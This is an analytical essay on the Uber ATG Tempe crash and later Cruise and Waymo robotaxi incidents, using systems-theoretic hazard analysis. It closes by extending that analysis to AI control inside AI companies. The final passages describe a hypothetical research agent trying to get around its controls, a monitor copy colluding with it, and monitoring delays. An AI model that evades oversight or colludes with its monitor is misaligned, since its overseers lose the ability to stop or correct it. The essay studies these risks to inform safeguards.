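The ADS tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds and misclassified her throughout. When Uber ATG simulated the crash scenario with its revised software, the software recognised her and braked in time to avoid hitting her. That result did not depend on an attentive operator, Volvo's braking or a better-run company. The test was unusually close to a controlled experiment for an accident investigation, because the software changed while the road, the sensor data and the pedestrian stayed the same.

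The view that the machine-learning component failed also fits the product Uber ATG was trying to build. The company reportedly planned a driverless taxi service, with no operator to correct a wrong label. Better supervision makes the tests safer, but the finished car would have to rely on its own perception.

Many accounts of the crash follow this reading. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces one in which the software "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker" and therefore spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian. This conflates the wrong label with the missing crossing goal, which were separate limitations. The account also calls the 0.2 seconds between alert and impact roughly a human reaction time, although IIHS puts a driver's fastest reaction at about one second.

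An early argument that a machine-learning component had failed focused on detection. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), written two months after the crash, called it shocking that Uber's systems had been unable to detect the pedestrian. It reported tests of several object-recognition programs on the dashboard-camera video that Uber had released, and cited a study by Intel, whose Mobileye system detected her one second before the crash.

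The log later showed that the ADS had detected Herzberg early enough to respond but then misclassified her. The video was also a poor test, because it shows her only from about 2 seconds before impact. Even if a program had recognised her in the first possible frame, the ADS would have had barely enough room to stop within its braking limits. Detection one second before impact, as in Intel's study, would have been too late for the car to stop at all.

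### The systems reading

Uber ATG sent its cars onto public roads partly to find out where the software went wrong. The NTSB's central finding was that because the ADS was still in development, with "expectations of failure", the danger from its limitations depended on the safeguards around it. In Tempe, a wrong label led to a death because the car was travelling at 44 mph with no other working protection.

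Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that test cars like Uber's were "effectively in public beta-testing" and people should have expected them to fail, so the lack of adequate safety measures matters more than the failure itself. They compare the crash with a widely cited 2016 list of AI safety problems, which sorts accidents by the stage of technical design at which something went wrong. The crash fits the problem of safe exploration, which is how to limit the harm a system does while its developers are still training it.

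Uber ATG had installed a camera to supervise its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. The crash therefore only superficially resembles another standard problem, absent supervision, in which nobody is in a position to correct the system. Raji and Dobbe conclude that lists of such problems concentrate on what the developer builds and miss how people in an organisation use it, or fail to use it.

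The paper makes one factual error. It says the NTSB named Uber ATG's inadequate safety culture as the official cause, but the official probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment. The argument still holds because it depends on the car being a prototype, not on how the NTSB ranked the causes.

In a short position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that as systems contain more AI, the focus of assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use, moves from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should move the other way. In the Tempe case, an assessor concerned with "safe AI" would examine the classifier's accuracy, while one concerned with "safe use" would examine how fast the car may go and who must be watching, given that this accuracy is uncertain. Uber ATG could have decided both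 in 2018 without solving pedestrian recognition.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology develops this position further in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which introduces Leveson's work to people concerned with AI. It treats safety as an emergent property, existing only in the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions. AlgoSoc's *Safe frontier model is an oxymoron*, an opinion piece presenting his views, states that "more reliable software is not necessarily safer". The Tempe record gives this claim some support. By Landsberg's account, Uber ATG removed the second operator partly because the tests were going well, so apparent progress in the software may have weakened the main protection against its errors.

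### Four places where things went wrong

"Component" and "controls" are broad terms, so the table sorts the failures by location. Its last column shows whether engineers could have found each failure by testing the classifier alone.

| Location | What went wrong | Visible in a test of the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception output | The label switched between vehicle, other and bicycle, and was never pedestrian | Yes, if the test included people wheeling bicycles at night |
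| Rules that used the output | A new label wiped the tracking history; an "other" object counted as stationary; emergency braking waited a second | No, only in a test that fed changing labels to the prediction and braking software |
| Requirements | The design did not allow for people crossing midblock, alert the operator when an emergency began or replace all the protection Volvo's system had offered | No, because software can meet an incomplete requirement perfectly |
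| Supervision of testing | One operator per car, recordings that managers seldom checked, and a safety manager who also had to run the fleet | No |

The first location probably involved machine learning. The second looks mostly like deliberate engineering, although the origin of the lane goals is unknown. Macrae classifies the loss of tracking history as "hazard masking", because a technical rule hid a danger the sensors had measured.

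Uber ATG's requirements limited its Tempe tests to 45 mph, excluded highways, and did not allow the ADS to drive in heavy rain or snow. They set no restriction on lighting, so the cars could run at the same top speed by day and by night. A company that knew how well its software recognised people in the dark could have set a lower limit for night tests, or shown that it did not need one.

Whether any of this counts as a component failure depends on the definition. In Leveson's chemical plant, each component met its specification, so none had failed. A learned classifier seldom has such a specification. Engineers train it on labelled examples and measure how often it is right. If they accept a classifier that is right 99 times in 100, one error in 100 does not mean it has broken down. The labels were certainly errors, but the NTSB does not report what accuracy Uber ATG required, so nobody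 can show that they breached a specification.

Every XC90 in Uber ATG's fleet ran the same system, so any of the other cars would presumably have treated Herzberg the same way. This points to a design fault rather than a breakdown in one car, but the fault could lie in the perception software, the braking rules or the staffing, since the cars shared all three.

Makers of individual parts can truthfully defend them. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) reports that Velodyne, which made the lidar, said its product could detect a pedestrian but did not decide when to brake. Uber ATG's engineers could have said something similar about the brakes, which responded to every command, and the prediction software, which ran as programmed.

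### What single changes would have done

The next table takes one change at a time and leaves everything else as it was. The ratings of the evidence are the author's.

| Change | Likely effect | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised perception and prediction software | Prevents the crash | Uber ATG's simulation | Moderate: the company tested its own software and had changed many things at once |
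| Keeping the tracking history, with the same labels | Might prevent it | The author's constant-velocity forecast | Weak: the lane goal for a bicycle might have overridden the forecast |
| Adding a midblock-crossing goal for pedestrians | None | The log, which never labels Herzberg a pedestrian | Fairly strong |
| Removing the one-second delay, with the same braking limits | Impact at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39 | The author's calculation | Moderate |
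| Leaving Volvo's braking on | Prevents or softens it | Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's track test | Moderate: neither included interference from Uber ATG's radars |
| An attentive operator | Probably prevents it | The NTSB's timing and the police visibility test | Fairly strong, though people react later when they supervise |
| A second person in the car | Probably prevents it | None direct; a colleague would very likely have noticed the show | Moderate |
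| Live monitoring of the operator's gaze | Probably prevents it | A 26.5-second look down more than 20 minutes earlier | Moderate: it assumes that a supervisor would have acted |
| A top speed of 25 mph | Impact at about 25 mph | The author's calculation, below | Moderate |
| A compulsory state permit | Uncertain | California's permit, which Uber ATG had obtained | Weak |

Uber ATG adopted the 25 mph limit when it resumed road tests. To see what it might have done in Tempe, suppose that a slower car had been on course to hit Herzberg at the same point, and that the ADS had again registered the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) the car would then have been:

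11.2 × 1.2 ≈ 13.4 m away

Within the original braking limits, the car needed about 16 metres to stop from that speed. The ADS would therefore have suppressed braking for a second, as before, and the car would have hit her at about 25 mph, with roughly 40 percent of the energy of the real impact. With the braking settings Uber ATG introduced after the crash, and no delay, the car would have stopped in time, within about 11 metres.

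A lower speed and quicker braking, both changes outside the perception software, could therefore have saved Herzberg even if every label had stayed wrong. This argument supports the systems reading, but it is no stronger as evidence than Uber ATG's simulation, because it rests on simple arithmetic and assumes that the ADS would have recognised the danger at the same moment.

Writers who favour the systems reading sometimes overstate what the controls would have achieved. Macrae calls it "established" that Volvo's system would likely have prevented a fatal collision, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* attributes a similar finding to the NTSB. The NTSB wrote only that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

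### Why several remedies do not point to one cause

The argument that bad software killed Herzberg because better software would have saved her applies equally to the operator and to Volvo's braking. Identifying a remedy that would have prevented the crash therefore does not single out one cause.

A simplified model shows why. Let S mean that the software predicts the crossing, V that Volvo's braking is on and works, and O that the operator is watching. Assume that any one of them is enough to save her. Then:

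death = (not S) and (not V) and (not O)

All three safeguards were missing on the night of the crash. Any one of them would have saved Elaine Herzberg, so each absence passes the usual "but for" test of a cause. If a car has five safeguards and each would be enough alone, every death could have been prevented in five ways. Counting those ways shows how many safeguards were missing, but not which of them mattered most.

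Probabilities do not settle the matter either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misses 1 crossing pedestrian in 100, and that Volvo's system and the operator each miss 1 in 10. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now the company switches off Volvo's system, and the operator, who has come to trust the car, misses half of the pedestrians that the software misses:

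0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The risk is now 50 times higher, although the software is as good as before. This illustrates the systems reading. But a company could also return the risk to its earlier level by making its software 50 times better, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer either kind of repair.

The systems reading is more useful to a manager deciding whether to run tests next week, because a company can put a second person in each car within days, while nobody can make a classifier 50 times better on demand. An engineer with several years to build a driverless car, however, has good reason to concentrate on perception.

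The remedies also leave open who is responsible. *Designing Accountable Systems* models the crash with three agents, Uber, Volvo and the safety driver, and compares three designs for controlling the car. Its aim is to structure a system so that people can clearly assign accountability if something goes wrong. On this approach, a developer should decide before the car goes on the road who is accountable for braking.

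### Hazard analysis for learned components

In STPA, the preventive counterpart of CAST, the analyst draws the control structure and identifies how each command could be dangerous. A command can be dangerous if a controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Uber ATG's one-second delay is an example of braking too late. Engineers developed this method for systems whose parts they could specify, so it may need changes when a controller has learned its behaviour from data.

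*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often autonomous road vehicles, and finds two gaps. First, most of the papers analyse only how a system operates after release. According to the survey's summary table, only two also cover development. Records of what went wrong in operation are normally enough to find the cause of a failure in ordinary software, but when a learned component fails, the cause may lie in the data, the training or the structure of the model, which those records alone may not reveal. Second, all 31 papers treat the learned component as the smallest unit and do not look inside it.

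Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA. It adds control loops for each stage of a model's life, from preparing the data to release, and it can divide a neural network into its layers. They tried it on an automatic emergency braking system and compared the result with an earlier STPA of such a system.

A similar analysis of Uber ATG's classifier would examine whether the training scenes included people wheeling bicycles after dark, how annotators had labelled them, and whether anyone had measured how steady the labels were as an object moved. The NTSB's report covers none of this, and gives much more detail on Uber ATG's staffing and policies than on how the company trained its software. This imbalance may account for part of the systems reading's apparent strength, because analysts can build explanations only from what investigators recorded.

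*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Conventional control software has separate modules for perception, path planning and movement, which engineers can check one at a time. A program trained by reinforcement learning may instead go straight from sensor readings to actions, leaving no internal control structure for STPA to analyse.

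Senczyszyn and colleagues solve this by dividing the mission instead of the software. In their example, they split a small delivery drone's flight through a forest into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They then test the trained program in each phase under growing disturbances, such as noisy sensors, a half-blocked field of view, slow motors and winds of up to 40 mph. When a disturbance leads to a hazard, they change the training and test again. They acknowledge that this cannot give formal guarantees for every neural network. Their method also makes testing the learned component itself a necessary part of hazard analysis, which defenders of component-level assurance have long wanted.

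Uber ATG's software had separate stages and logged the label that passed between them, so investigators could distinguish a wrong label from a bad rule for using it. If a single network had converted lidar data directly into braking commands, the first two locations in the table of failures would have merged, and the log might have shown only that the car did not stop.

Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published scenario about controlling such a model and found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Mylius recommends it as a complement to existing model evaluations. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must at all times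 match or exceed the system's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constraint would have suited Uber ATG, which reduced its oversight in the autumn of 2017 while the ADS continued to do all the driving.

### Objections to the systems reading

Discarding the tracking history was a design flaw, and whether it counts as a component failure depends on what the component is. The flaw lay outside the classifier but inside the ADS as a whole. If the whole ADS is the component, the one-second delay was also inside it, and "component failure" covers nearly everything in the car except the operator and Volvo's equipment. STPA can deal with the flaw under either definition, since Diemert and Weber list software bugs among the causes it considers.

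There is still a good argument for component-level assurance here, because a simple test could have exposed the flaw. An engineer could have given the prediction software a steadily moving object whose label kept changing, then checked whether the forecast followed the object's motion. Running that test doesn't require a safety management system, but a hazard analysis gives engineers a reason to think of it.

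Another objection is that controls are made of components too. Volvo's system had to recognise pedestrians with a radar and a camera, and a gaze monitor has to detect where a driver is looking. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, examines a later case in which a car had not detected the pedestrian underneath it, so a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe caused harm. Extra controls can also interfere with one another, which was Uber ATG's original reason for switching off City Safety.

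A backup can be imperfect as long as it fails in different circumstances from the system it backs up. Volvo's system did not use Uber ATG's labels or its rule about tracking history, so errors in either would not have affected it. The operator was a less independent backup, because a person tends to watch less closely as the automation improves. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) argues that greater automation challenges the car industry's reliance on human control as a primary means of dealing with hazards. The objection is right that a company cannot make up for weak perception merely by adding people to watch the system, because the company also has to know how well they watch.

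Hindsight is a problem for both readings, because once we know how Herzberg died, every safeguard or software change that might have saved her looks obvious. One way to correct for this is to ask what people had recognised before 18 March 2018. Uber ATG could already see the risks of jaywalkers and inattentive operators. It had used two-person crews until the previous autumn, trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and caught 18 operators using phones. After the 2016 crash in Florida, the NTSB had also recommended that six carmakers develop better ways to sense when a driver was not engaged and to alert the driver.

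It is less clear that the software flaws were known before the crash. Business Insider's sources said engineers knew the software had trouble recognising pedestrians and predicting their paths, but nothing in the public record shows that anyone had noticed how changing labels, lost history and stationary forecasts could combine. Blaming the engineers for that combination therefore involves more hindsight than blaming managers for leaving the operators unsupervised.

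The most difficult objection to a systems account is that it can be made to fit any facts. If the software fails, the analyst blames the missing safeguard. If the safeguard fails, the analyst blames whoever should have checked it, and so on up to the government. Since Leveson's definition of inadequate control includes broken parts, no crash could refute the account.

That is true of the general theory, but claims about a particular crash can still be wrong. Investigators might have found a faulty lidar in this one car, or an alert operator who braked promptly but could not avoid Herzberg. Uber ATG's files might have contained a careful assessment, backed by tests, of how safe the car was with one operator, restricted braking and Volvo's system off. Any of these findings would have shifted the explanation towards bad luck or the perception software. The NTSB found no sensor fault and no such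 assessment, and it found that the operator was looking down.

Evidence about earlier versions of the software could still weaken the systems reading. The NTSB does not report how those versions treated people wheeling bicycles. If Uber ATG's old logs showed that the cars had handled thousands of such encounters correctly until a recent update introduced the error, managers would have had better grounds for relying on the software than they now seem to have had. The case against the managers would be stronger if the logs showed labels changing on every other trip.

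Comparing companies would be a more demanding test. If developers with software of similar quality had as many serious crashes per mile with attentive operators and strong safety management as others had without them, the controls would explain little. The Tempe record doesn't contain this comparison. It includes a simulation of better software in the same situation, but no test of the March 2018 software with better controls.

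## Does the same pattern appear in later accidents and other AI systems?

Two later robotaxi cases repeat part of the Tempe pattern. In each, the car detected the person or vehicle involved, then followed a rule that increased the danger. Neither car had anyone in the driver's seat, so a distracted operator cannot explain either case.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a four-lane street there against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the lane of an approaching Cruise car, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan in that lane hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled.

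In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined how the car behaved. Philip Koopman combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | The Cruise car's response |
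|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the car's lane | Speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, predicting that she will be clear in time |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's point to a possible collision | Does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Continues at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Speeds up slightly |
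| −0.25 | Software detects something in the way | Begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Remains still for a twentieth of a second |
| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath | Tries to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | None |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her by requesting braking 0.78 seconds before impact, as she landed in its lane. Stopping within 21.5 feet from 18.4 mph takes an average of about 0.53 g by the author's calculation, ignoring any delay in the brakes, and the car briefly reached 1.17 g that night. A human driver could not have reacted in time, since Exponent puts human reaction time in such a case at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. But Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted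 when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its own figure, because that reaction would have come two seconds earlier than the braking request it calculated would be enough.

The worst error came after the impact. The car estimated where it had hit something from the object's last tracked position. Its lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, off to one side, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, whereas a side impact called for pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map caused it to reject the spot and keep moving.

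A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the impact. The car stopped only because its software registered a malfunction when one wheel turned differently from the others. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

### How it compares with Tempe

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Misclassification, which was prominent in Tempe, did not affect the Cruise vehicle's decision to pull over, because Cruise's collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person. Uber ATG's software had disregarded an unidentified object unless it was directly in the vehicle's path. Cruise's rule was safer, but it did not protect against errors in position.

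Uber ATG's car acted too late and Cruise's acted too soon. Uber ATG's car withheld braking for a second and relied on an operator who was not watching. Cruise's car moved off almost at once after the impact and was already pulling over when remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds. In neither case had the designers made the car's next action depend on whether a person was supervising it at that moment.

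Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again. He also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that one could have prevented the dragging. Tempe is a reason for caution about any claim that a person in the car would have helped, but preventing the dragging would have been easier than the Tempe operator's task. Someone who has just felt the car run over something does not need to have stayed vigilant for 39 minutes to know that it should not move. Exponent agreed that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating.

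Pulling over is normally sensible. Other Cruise cars had blocked traffic and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged the company to get its cars out of the way quickly, though this is a guess about motive. Both commissioned reports excluded Cruise's wider safety processes, so there is much less evidence about Cruise's management than the NTSB gathered about Uber ATG's.

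### What Cruise told its regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff who briefed NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day did not mention it. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video and waited for questions, which officials did not ask. Poor internet connections probably prevented the officials from seeing the video clearly. The company's next two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

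Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that had omitted the Nissan. It did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. That finding is tentative, because the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

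On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. It also paused driverless trips everywhere but continued to run cars with safety drivers, so it changed both the software and the supervision. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left the company.

Arizona had asked Uber ATG for almost nothing. California had a permit system and had allowed Cruise to remove the driver. The state could stop the service under that system, but its officials needed to know what the car had done in the crash to decide when to do so, and they depended on Cruise to tell them.

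Quinn Emanuel wrote that the crash would never have happened but for the hit-and-run driver. That is true, just as Herzberg would probably have lived if the Tempe operator had been watching. But the hit-and-run driver's misconduct does not explain why the automated car drove off with someone underneath it.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

The best later support for the component reading comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In the autumn of 2025, its driverless cars began passing school buses that had stopped to load or unload children. One incident, in Atlanta on 22 September, led the federal regulator to open the investigation recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

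Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long used a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

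Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The recall lists only a software remedy, with no change in staffing or supervision.

On this evidence, the component reading fits well. The behaviour appeared with one release, and Waymo could describe it, date it and write a correction for the whole fleet within weeks. The fault was in the code, though a better safety culture might have caught it sooner. Waymo also had the kind of feedback that Uber ATG neglected. Its own monitoring recorded the first known event, but the company recognised the event's significance only later.

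But the learned or predictive part was not clearly at fault on its own. The feature for giving way to priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until it began receiving the new predictions. Waymo's remedy ranked staying stopped for a school bus above getting out of the way. Of the four places where things went wrong in Tempe, this problem belongs with the rules that used the software's output. It counts as a component failure if the component is the whole driving system, but not if it is the prediction software alone. The recall report does not explain why Waymo's pre-release tests missed the problem.

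The author infers another similarity among the three cases. Each company had written a rule to prevent a real nuisance: needless hard braking at Uber ATG, stopped cars in traffic at Cruise, and cars that hold up buses at Waymo. Each rule then applied where the nuisance was trivial compared with the danger. In a hazard analysis, engineers could look for such rules by listing every feature that makes the car less cautious and asking when it should be overridden.

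### What happened after the fix

The problem continued after the software update. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Nobody was hurt.

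Here the software detected its uncertainty and requested help, as Koopman thinks Cruise's car should have done, but the person gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers evidently make this mistake too, which gives Waymo some grounds for comparing its cars with them. However, a software fault or a poor procedure for remote staff can affect a whole fleet, whereas human drivers make the mistake individually.

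In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in place, and the agency wants to know why. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That suggests an improvement, though citations don't include violations that nobody recorded.

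How far this case supports the component reading depends on what caused the later incidents. If the cars mostly drove on by themselves, the first repair was incomplete and the software is still the main problem, but if remote workers mostly told them to go, the failure is now in supervision. The NTSB has also been investigating, and Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

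Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Like Uber ATG's later 25 mph limit, such a restriction reduces the danger while engineers are still looking for the fault.

Waymo has also used restrictions of this kind in two recalls, before it had a final repair for either. After finding that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to a 2026 recall notice from NHTSA. For cars that might drive into standing water, it first tightened the weather limits and updated its maps, according to another NHTSA notice.

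Remote staff can also work as a safeguard. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. The NTSB reports that a remote worker called 911 before directing the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. In the Cruise accident, the car had pulled over by itself, and there is no sign that anyone at the company called emergency services.

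### Hazard analysis for general-purpose AI

AI companies use their own general-purpose models to write code and run experiments. The controls around such a model include monitoring software, human reviewers, limits on what it can access, and managers who can stop the work. Two recent studies apply systems-theoretic methods to this arrangement.

Mylius analysed an AI agent that assists with research inside an AI company and can read and edit its code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, and the loss to prevent is a leak of confidential material. Mylius drew the control structure and worked out how each command in it could become dangerous. For example, the responsible team might shut the agent down too late, or a human reviewer might approve harmful work as safe. The second example is similar to the wrong answer in Austin because in both cases the system relies on a person's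 judgment, and the person's mistake removes the protection.

Mylius saw a gap in the companies' published safety frameworks, which mentioned workshops and expert forecasts but no systematic method for finding hazards. Using STPA, the preventive method based on Leveson's model, Mylius found causes that a looser discussion might miss. But the study was only a demonstration. It followed one of 18 hazards in depth, explored four unsafe commands, and left out everything that happens before the agent is deployed.

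Mylius cites some practical evidence from ordinary software, a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for weaknesses in a service. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it concerns the reliability of a conventional service, and it is easier to judge what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

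Carlucci and colleagues looked at more of the organisation in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They define loss of control inside a company as the point at which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a typical AI company from public documents and applied three methods to the model.

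The first method, STECA, which checks a plan for missing controllers and feedback, produced about 50 items. The public documents described monitoring and access limits in some detail, but named nobody responsible for setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, or reporting incidents. They also gave one named controller the authority to expand a system's use, but named none with the authority to reduce it. Before the crash, Uber ATG similarly had no safety plan to specify who assessed which risk.

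The STPA analysis drew attention to delay, because a correct decision to stop an agent is of little use if it comes after the damage. It compares a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which an agent acts. An agent that made one change a minute, for example, would make 30 before anyone saw the first. The number of changes made during the delay is equivalent to a car's stopping distance, and a company can reduce it by shortening the monitoring delay or slowing the agent down.

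The third method, FRAM, which Stanton had also tried on the Tempe crash, suggested that routine practice can gradually make safeguards less independent and less suited to the system they protect. Something like this happened at Uber ATG in the autumn of 2017, when two separate decisions about different safeguards each left more of the protection to the other one.

Carlucci and colleagues caution that a controller missing from public documents may exist inside a company, and that other analysts might draw the structure differently. Public documents may also describe a control that the company rarely uses, which is at least as serious a problem. An outsider who read that Uber ATG had a camera facing each operator would have counted it as a control, and only investigators with access to the company could learn how seldom anyone watched the recordings.

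### Where the analogy with a car breaks down

Uber ATG's cars drove the same Tempe loop repeatedly, so the company could have listed most of what they would meet there, including people crossing midblock. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every situation in which people will use it, because they can give it almost any task, but the developer can still restrict which tools and files the model may use. Both studies made the problem manageable by considering only use inside a single company, which leaves out use by the public.

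AI agents also don't present a single physical hazard. In Tempe, the danger was a car heading towards a person, and we can calculate when it became too late to stop from the distance, speed and braking force. No such formula exists for an AI agent. Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating probabilities because there is no accepted way to break a loss of control into measurable steps, and no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate.

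The harm from losing control of an AI system is harder to specify than Herzberg's death, which was clearly a loss and had a definite time and place. People could lose control gradually, without any event that an investigator could call the start. The analysis also depends on whose losses it counts. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the company's point of view, and acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, since the worst effects could fall on society.

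Uber ATG's software made errors, but it had no aims of its own and could not learn when the operator was looking away. Mylius's scenario, by contrast, allows for an agent that tries to get around its controls and a monitor, another copy of the same model, that cooperates with it. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates could then understate the risk. In a hypothetical case where three safeguards each miss one harmful action in 10, all three will miss the same action only once in 1,000 times if their misses are independent. If the agent finds a weakness that all three share, the figure could be as high as one in 10, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not lower it.
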